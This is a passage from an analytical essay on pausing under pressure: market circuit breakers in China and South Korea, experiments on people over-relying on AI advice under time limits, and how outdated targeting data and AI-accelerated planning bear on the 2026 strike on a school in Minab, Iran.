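On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, trading halted at 13:12, when the index was down 5 per cent. It resumed 15 minutes later, and by 13:33 the index was down 7 per cent. On Thursday the index was down 5 per cent again at 9:42, twelve minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at 9:57, and the market closed for the day at 9:58. The regulators suspended the rule from the next morning. Chinese shares had lost more than a tenth of their value in four trading days.

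In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues studied second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the CSI 300 fell towards a trigger, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. Traders wanted to trade more, but the number of offers available to them did not increase. Ordinary volatility did not rise, and neither did the chance that the next price change would be a fall. In an earlier period without circuit breakers, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered them, the chance of a jump did not depend on how close the index was to the would-be trigger.

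This supports the magnet effect, but the evidence comes from only four days of trading, in a market that had recently crashed. Jian and colleagues say that no major economic news came out in those days. That is doubtful, because a weak survey of Chinese factories came out on 4 January, the central bank let the currency fall on 7 January, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Share prices kept falling that month after regulators dropped the rule, so the circuit breaker was not the only cause.

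The narrow gap between the two Chinese triggers probably made matters worse. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so anyone who had to sell that day had a strong reason to do so at once. In the United States, the first two triggers are six percentage points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

### South Korea in 2026

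South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, repeatedly triggered safety mechanisms through much of 2026. A fall of 8 per cent triggers a market-wide circuit breaker. A milder mechanism, the sidecar, holds back program trading, in which computers buy or sell many shares at once. Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that if futures on the KOSPI 200 index move by 5 per cent and stay there for a minute, the exchange holds back program orders in that direction for five minutes. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue. The sidecar is meant to stop sharp moves in futures from spreading to shares.

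Sidecars used to be rare on the KOSPI. According to Digital Today (2026), it had none in 14 of the years since 2001. It had 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. In 2026 it had 43 by 30 July and 62 by 25 November, more than the 60 of the previous 24 years combined (Edaily, *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다*, 2026). Another followed on 4 December, when shares on both the KOSPI and the smaller Kosdaq fell by 5 to 6 per cent (Edaily, *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 63.

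Full circuit breakers have been less common. On 13 July, the KOSPI had its seventh of the year and 13th in its history, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). Money Today's *Sidecar (futures market circuit breaker) and circuit breaker triggered 83 times* (2026) gives a total of 13 for the year by 29 July, apparently for the KOSPI and Kosdaq combined. The Kosdaq had at least one more on 15 October, bringing the year's total to at least 14.

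On that October day, the exchange imposed a sidecar and then a circuit breaker, but the Kosdaq still closed sharply lower. The next day the index rose so fast that the exchange held back program buying, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). On 28 and 29 July, shares also kept falling after a sidecar until a circuit breaker stopped trading.

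Critics quoted by Lee say that orders pile up during the five-minute halt and flood in afterwards, that investors rush to trade before the trigger, and that frequent use has weakened the mechanism. The economist Shin Se-don replies that the market had overheated and was bound to fall. Im (2026) adds in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the sidecar cannot distinguish a real disruption from a brief imbalance caused by one large order.

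This evidence is not enough to judge whether sidecars work. A circuit breaker after a sidecar does not show that the sidecar failed, because the market might have fallen faster without it. The number of triggers does not measure harm either, since it partly reflects how volatile the market was. A better test would compare days when futures moved just over 5 per cent with days when they stopped just short, and Korea now has more than 60 triggers from a single year to use in it. The comparison would be less reliable if traders rush to trade as the trigger approaches, because the difference between the two groups of days would then not be due to chance alone.

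The count does show the weakness of a fixed trigger: one meant for emergencies can become routine when markets are volatile. Korea has used the 5 per cent threshold since 2001. If daily moves in the futures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 per cent, a 5 per cent move should practically never happen. At a standard deviation of 3 per cent, it should happen about one day in ten. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so these figures are only a rough illustration. Hautsch and Horvath recommend that pause rules take account of how volatile a share already is.

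The United States introduced sidecars in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, and dropped them in 1999. According to Lee, the SEC had found that halts could make it harder to find the right price. Hong Kong has a rule that lets trading in a large company's shares continue for five minutes, but only within a set price range.

### Why a market is easier to stop

A trading halt works partly because it stops everyone at once. A trader who waits while others sell may get a worse price, so each has a reason to hurry until a halt removes it for all of them. American trading pauses apply on every exchange in the country for this reason. By contrast, a president who delays a launch does not stop a missile that may be on its way, and a warship that holds its fire does not slow an attacking aircraft. A delay that binds only one side can even increase the pressure if the other side uses it to prepare.

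Halts also do little harm compared with holding fire in a battle, which can get people killed within minutes. Somebody who needs to sell may have to wait 15 minutes, or until the next day, and may lose money. Exchanges can therefore set their triggers low and accept many needless halts, just as reactor designers accept needless shutdowns.

Exchanges can also undo some mistakes. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from earlier prices. An air strike can't be undone, so a delay before one could be worth much more than a delay before a trade. But market data can't be used to estimate the size of the benefit from rules that delay the use of weapons.

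Finally, thousands of people in a paused market can make money by showing that the current price is wrong, and they produced the corrections in Tokyo. Nobody on the Vincennes had a similar incentive to say that the aircraft was climbing, and a few more minutes would have helped only if someone had used them to check its altitude.

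## Experiments on AI advice under time pressure

The display that the US Navy tested after the Vincennes disaster showed officers the evidence and left them to draw the conclusion. Many newer decision-support systems recommend an answer. A person with little time can check the recommendation or simply accept it, but checking uses up some of the time the software saved. Whether advice reduces mistakes therefore depends partly on how much people still check it when they are in a hurry.

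### Ten minutes or thirty

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment that varied both the time limit and when participants got help from a chatbot. The study asked 393 Americans to imagine sitting on a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the water supply and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of mixed reliability and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

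About half the participants had 10 minutes, which people in pilot tests had found too short, and the rest had 30. Some could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model loaded with the documents, for the first third of their time, some for the last third and some throughout. Others had no chatbot. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors.

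| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People did best with the chatbot from the start when they had 10 minutes, but those who began alone did better when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes added three points for people without a chatbot but less than one point for people who had it early.

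The evidence that the time limit changed the value of early help is strong, but the evidence for the individual comparisons is weaker. With 10 minutes, participants with early access to the chatbot clearly scored higher than those with late access, but their lead over participants with no chatbot could be due to chance. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay scores between the four groups was statistically significant.

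Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments people came up with without the chatbot. People who started alone made about two more of these with 30 minutes than with 10, while the extra time added almost none for people who started with the chatbot. People who had the chatbot throughout recalled the main idea of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people who worked alone. Late access had one clear benefit in the longer sessions, where it led to essays that were less one-sided than those written without a chatbot and contained just as many arguments.

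The score measures how thorough an essay is, because the council's problem has no right answer. GPT-4o is much weaker than the models available in late 2026, and a better model might have raised the scores of people who started with it. The finding about extra time still matters for crises that last for days. In October 1962 a chatbot could have drafted the rival plans for Kennedy's advisers on the first afternoon, but they might then have learned less from the plans.

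### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured mistakes using logic puzzles with known answers. People chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a less effective one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0.

The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so somebody who always followed it would score 0.70. One group saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mixture of formats, and a smaller group got no advice.

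Two clocks on the screen created the time pressure. One counted down the whole session. The other suggested 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red at zero, but people could keep working after that. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between shifts with and without clocks. The comparison was unreliable because people who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after the clocks were gone. The second experiment gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with clocks or without.

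| | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Flawed advice followed, no clock | Flawed advice followed, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The last two columns measure over-reliance, the share of second-best or wrong recommendations on which a person gave the same answer as the AI.

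Time pressure lowered the average score by 0.15 for people without advice but by only 0.03 for people with it. When they were in a hurry, people who saw the advice first followed far more of the flawed recommendations. Their average score hardly changed, probably because they were also quicker to accept good recommendations. The smaller drop in score therefore doesn't show that the AI protected people from haste.

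When people under time pressure gave their own answer before seeing the advice, over-reliance fell from 59 to 44 per cent, but each puzzle took 14 seconds longer and scores did not improve significantly. Based on these averages, a person in a 20-minute session would complete roughly 29 puzzles, score 22 points and accept seven flawed recommendations with advice first, against 22 puzzles, 17 points and four flawed recommendations when answering first. Which format is better depends on the job. An emergency ward with a long queue might reasonably choose the faster one. For a warning officer with a single alarm, a better chance of spotting a false one is worth an extra 14 seconds.

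Swaroop and colleagues could partly predict who would over-rely on the AI from their early behaviour. They split people into the half who followed flawed advice more and the half who followed it less. The half a person was in during the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, both with and without time pressure. The strength of the link implies that roughly two-thirds of people stayed in the same half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. None of the personality traits measured by questionnaire was a statistically significant predictor.

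In the first experiment, over-reliance during the first shift predicted later behaviour among the 59 people whose first shift was timed, but not among the 41 whose first shift was untimed. These groups are small, but the results suggest that screening staff this way without time pressure would reveal little about how they will use a tool in a hurry.

### Why advice can raise the average and still do harm

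The average can hide the damage, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, while a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time when unhurried and 65 per cent when rushed.

With advice, the person checks some recommendations and accepts the rest. A check catches wrong advice 75 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of the time it makes the person reject advice that was right. Assume that people check 80 per cent of recommendations at leisure but only 20 per cent in a hurry. The share of correct decisions is then:

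accuracy = a(1 − c × r) + (1 − a) × c × d

Here a is the AI's accuracy, c the share of advice the person checks, r the chance that a check rejects right advice, and d the chance that it catches wrong advice. For a hurried person with advice, this gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.05) + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.906. Out of 1,000 decisions, the numbers correct are:

| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) | All cases |
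|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, at leisure | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Alone, in a hurry | 585 | 65 | 650 |
| With advice, at leisure | 864 | 60 | 924 |
| With advice, in a hurry | 891 | 15 | 906 |

A person with AI advice makes only 18 fewer correct decisions out of 1,000 when hurried. But when the AI is wrong, the hurried person with advice gets 15 out of 100 decisions right, while an equally hurried person without it gets 65. Advice leads to 306 more correct decisions when the AI is right and 50 fewer when it is wrong.

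This trade-off favors using the AI if all mistakes are equally harmful. If a mistake in the second column does more than about six times as much harm as one in the first, the hurried person would do better without the AI. That could happen if the AI fails mainly in unusual situations, where a wrong decision may also be hardest to undo.

The example assumes that the person finds the cases the AI gets wrong no harder than the others. In practice, both might misread a blurred image, and the person would then lose less by following the advice. A more accurate AI does not necessarily solve the problem. If an AI that was 98 per cent accurate led people to check only 5 per cent of its advice, they would be right about 98 per cent of the time but would catch fewer than 4 in 100 of its errors.

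### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Experts also accept wrong advice, though the effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Doctors need this figure to know whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. Each specialist judged 20 images unaided, then the same images two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

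| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgements that wrong advice overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The researchers counted a judgement as right if it put the sample on the correct side of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Wrong advice overturned 38 right judgements out of 560, about 7 per cent. This happened no more often with the countdown than without it, but the errors in those cases were larger. The specialists also moved further towards the AI's figure under the countdown, covering on average 54 per cent of the distance from their earlier estimate, compared with 48 per cent without it.

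The AI improved the average estimate but did slightly more harm than good at the 25 per cent threshold, where it led specialists to correct 29 wrong judgements and abandon 38 right ones. The 7 per cent figure understates the risk from bad advice, because it is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right.

Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the AI round always came second. Specialists may also classify a borderline sample differently the second time without any advice, and no comparison group repeated the task unaided. With only 19 overturned judgements in each condition, the difference in the size of the errors could easily be due to chance.

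Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether time limits make people rely on machines more. Other researchers treat the question as closer to settled. For example, the 2026 paper *Offloading Score* proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools and tests it by checking whether programmers given one hour score higher than those given four.

The experiments may disagree partly because they shortened different stages of the decision. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and others in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time for the first answer did not consistently change how much they relied on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, similarly reports that people with more time were more likely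 to switch from their first decision to the AI's. Haste can therefore lead people to accept bad advice if they see it before deciding, and to reject good advice if they have already made up their minds.

### Friend or foe

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was their own country's or an enemy's. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, which could be wrong. After seeing it, they could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the recommendation as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

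People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people becoming overconfident in AI when they know a little about it.

People changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had a shorter time limit and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

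In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. When the AI contradicted their first answer in these rounds, cadets ended up following wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of these cases.

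The cadets may have resisted bad advice because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but there are other possible explanations. The cadets were right in 77 per cent of the practice rounds and the public in 52 per cent, which is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in resistance, however. Timing could also matter, because the surveys were three years apart and ChatGPT came out between them.

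The 45 per cent figure deserves at least as much attention. A crew that rejects a correct warning could end up like the Stark's. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes as a case of people overriding a machine, and the crew did act against the altitude their computers recorded. Training people to distrust AI would address only the error of following wrong advice, not that of rejecting correct advice.

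### A test modelled on Petrov's alarm

In one survey experiment, 113 people faced five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, in a position much like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first.

A control group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk estimate that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data, though the researcher had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group's AI performed well in all four, while the other's gave an absurdly high warning in one.

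In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

| Group | Launched a strike |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |

The AI's estimate drew only on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it gave them no independent evidence. People with the reliable AI still seem to have treated it as a separate source of evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that similarly found that people made more errors of this kind when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

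The percentages come from small groups and are consistent with 11 of 35 people with the reliable AI and 3 of 34 without one. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and a survey cannot reproduce the fear of starting a real nuclear war. No group got the warning from a human adviser, so we don't know whether people deferred to the AI because it was a machine or would have deferred to any source that had been right four times. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment shows over-reliance under time pressure but not whether the time pressure caused it.

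The result for the AI that failed once suggests a simple remedy of letting operators see the system make mistakes in training. However, the last crisis was a false alarm, so the experiment could not show whether these participants would also have dismissed a real warning.

### Making people think first

Designers can also build checking into the software through cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can see or accept the advice, for example by requiring their own answer first. An early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people explanations of the advice. But users did not get better results with the systems they trusted and liked more, and the designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

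*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the forcing in that work also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice, so overall performance did not significantly improve. In the worked example, suppose a hurried person has to check every recommendation, catches 75 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of the right ones. Correct decisions fall from 906 to 885, although the person now gets 75 of the 100 dangerous cases right instead of 15. Whether the checks are worthwhile again depends on how much worse the dangerous mistakes are.

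The kind of question also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, some people had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to work out how changing a step would alter the result, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, but participants found the question about changing a step more helpful. Asking both seemed no better and possibly worse. Adding questions therefore doesn't necessarily make AI use safer, and users' opinions are a poor guide to which questions work.

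*AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Here too, three forms of forcing failed to reduce the bias, especially among people with a low need for cognition.

Making people more careful does not necessarily help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but deferred more often to wrong advice, though that increase was only a trend. This fits the idea that extra time helps only if people spend it on the evidence.

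In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure who tended to over-rely on AI advice scored about 55 per cent on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. People who rarely over-relied did about as well either way and were usually faster with the advice first. A system could therefore slow down only the people and the problems that need it, but it would have to identify them correctly, and the experiment did not test such a system.

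Another option is to make checking quicker. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. The altitude arrow on the Navy's test display had this advantage. Checking a list of AI-selected targets is harder, because a commander may have to find out who is in a building.

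## AI-assisted targeting and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using AI on a large scale to plan their strikes, and critics quickly blamed the AI. The military's records still listed the building as part of a naval base. The case therefore raises the question of whether software that speeds up preparation also gives people more time to notice errors in the records.

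### From sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for finding targets and planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the company Palantir builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a research institute in Washington, describes how it works:

1. Maven gathers satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
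2. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets.
3. Analysts confirm or reject the labels.
4. A user picks a target, and an algorithm ranks the weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
5. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

At the start of the war, Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which scanned and summarised documents.

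Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI had cut work that usually took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, quotes him as adding that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports a smaller speedup, from hours or days to minutes. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is about a hundred times as much work per person, if the work was the same.

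These figures come from officials and from people who built or used the system, and none of them measures accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but gives no error rates to support this.

Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software made collection ten times faster, the work that took 97 of every 100 hours would take 9.7. Staff could spend the other 90 hours analysing the same targets, giving each one about thirty times as much analysis as before, or they could analyse each target for as long as they used to and get through about eight times as many.

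The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Much of the time Maven saved seems to have been used for more strikes. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes that *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) counts, though Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that it was unclear exactly how commanders were using it.

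### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards navy base. Its staff had announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264. The provincial governor said that the missiles hit at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but an injured teacher remembered the time as about 11:16. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths, counts at least two missiles, and Orenstein counts three.

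Published death tolls differ by about 25. Iranian authorities gave The New York Times the early figure of at least 175, which Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated. The July CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) used a figure from Iranian state media.

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | Not given |
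| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, in CNN's July report | 182 | 168 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier official total of 168 and includes a six-month-old fetus. CNN reported that 168 children were killed, but it may have mistaken the old total for a count of children. Airwars counted 157 dead and has names for all of them. Airwars and the prosecutor used different methods and reached nearly the same number, so a toll in the high 150s is the most credible. Members of Congress were still citing 175 dead in October.

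### How a school stayed on the target list

The building used to belong to the base. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times report that Defense One (2026) summarises. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this account to the Los Angeles Times, which also reported that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual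 entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (The New York Times, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the investigation, that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, sent Central Command a code that marked the school as a military target. Officers at Central Command used the outdated data to set the coordinates for the strike.

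The newspaper also reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. The analyst noticed the changes in the same year, so a better reading of the old imagery might have been enough to catch them.

The platform on which staff develop targets warned them that the information was old and needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on CNN. CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

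Much of this account rests on people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| American forces hit the school | Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack; unnamed officials say the preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible |
| The agency's data marked the school as military | People briefed on the inquiry |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019 | The Los Angeles Times' account of what investigators found |
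| Commanders bypassed the warnings | CNN's unnamed sources |
| Commanders skipped an optional check of the intelligence, called target vetting | Not established either way |
| AI put the school on the list | No public evidence; Central Command declined to comment in March |

The reports that the site was mislabelled are consistent with one another and with the satellite pictures, so that claim is fairly secure. Only CNN's sources support the claim about motive, and people inside the Pentagon who dislike how its leaders ran the war would have a reason to describe a mistake as a reckless choice.

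### AI speed or old data

*Defense One* argues that Central Command failed to compare the agency's data with newer imagery from another agency because Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, similarly warns that less time for human review raises the risk of error, but says AI's role at Minab is unclear. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

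Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the people who compiled the target lists were to blame. They said the naval base would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, and had probably been on a list that the military built up over decades. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. An AI system that compared new satellite pictures with old ones, or simply searched the internet, might have found the school. Unnamed officials also told The New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

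In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) blames the Pentagon's way of choosing targets. She thinks bad data probably led to the strike, but adds that AI spreads the effects of bad data at unprecedented speed and scale. Putting a human in the loop does not solve this, because people tend to defer to machines, as they did in the experiments on AI advice.

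The evidence suggests that the error came from old data. The false label was older than Maven's use in the war, and nobody has shown that an AI system recommended the school as a target. But the speed of the campaign could still have contributed, because the label caused no deaths until people acted on it.

Striking more targets also produces more mistakes, even if staff check each one as carefully as before. If 1 in 500 entries on a target list is badly wrong and the checks miss all of them, striking twice as many targets would produce about twice as many of these mistakes.

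| Targets struck in a day | Expected mistakes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 86% |

The military would have to cut the share of bad database entries from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 to strike ten times as many targets and keep the expected number of mistakes at 0.2. Maven let the military strike more targets, but the database behind it had not become proportionally more accurate.

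The only comparison over time that bears on Maven concerns Somalia. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting there and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI reduced it. The increase does not prove that Maven caused the harm, since other parts of a military campaign can change at the same time, but it is evidence against assuming that better software alone makes strikes safer.

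### Would a slower process have caught it?

More time alone would probably not have saved the school. The entry was wrong for about a decade, and several reviews left it unchanged. Human reviewers recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who did not compare new pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. Repeated checks add little when they all draw on one source, as with the database here and the faulty chip that fed several displays in 1980.

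Extra time would have helped if somebody had used it to check the warnings. As an invented example, suppose 300 of the 1,000 first-day targets carried a warning about old data, and an analyst needed two hours to check each warning by finding a recent picture and searching public sources. The checks would take 600 hours, which 25 analysts could finish in two 12-hour days, within the usual review period.

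Central Command might not have been able to find 25 such analysts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 there were barely any people to fill the posts. Even so, he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

Commanders had some reason to hurry, because an opening attack works best if it hits many targets before the enemy can move its weapons or fire back. That reason is much weaker for a building, which cannot move. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so no incoming missile or aircraft forced them to decide quickly. Commanders could have left any target with an unresolved warning off the first day's list and struck it later if it proved to be military.

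Human Rights Watch argues that the American military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, as the law requires. The missing check would have taken little effort, which supports that judgement. A rule that held back a strike until somebody had cleared the warning would probably have caught the error at Minab, but a fixed waiting period would have caught it only by luck.

### The people whose job was to check

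In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and later hired about 166 people to carry it out. The plan called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

According to a letter from members of Congress that the Office of Representative Crow (2026) published in October, Central Command's civilian-harm staff reportedly fell from more than ten people to one. The letter also gives a reported drop from more than thirty to seven at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required the Pentagon to set up. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI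 assistant to speed up the remaining work.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. Some of them had worked on it and so had reason to favour it, and nobody can know whether its staff would have looked at Minab. But the programme offered the kind of check that the targeting system lacked, because staff mapping schools would have started from civilian sources that did not depend on the faulty database.

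Crootof cites an expert study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. That suggests Minab was an extreme case of a common error, which the military had studied before it cut the staff.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a September Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity near targets, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

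Checking target entries against public maps is a better use of AI's speed than producing a longer target list, because a machine can compare thousands of entries far faster than analysts can. The check must use outside evidence, since an AI that rereads the old database will repeat its errors. Maven also cannot correct the master database, so a flag raised on one system may not reach the next person who uses the record, much as happened with the analyst's note in 2019.

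A flag also helps only if someone has to respond to it. If CNN's sources are right, the old system warned commanders about Minab and they went ahead anyway. Adding more warnings could make this worse, because a commander who sees flags on hundreds of targets may learn to dismiss them, much as missile-warning officers learned to expect false alarms. Officials say that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own, so the same commanders as before would decide whether to act on a flag.

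Better data checks would not prevent mistakes caused by weapons that miss their targets. On 1 September an explosion at a wedding in Kuhestak killed five civilians. The Washington Post reported that six American weapons had targeted a nearby communications complex and that one had missed, and it quoted an official who saw a "high likelihood" of American responsibility. People who knew about the wedding might have postponed the strike.

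### An inquiry without a published report

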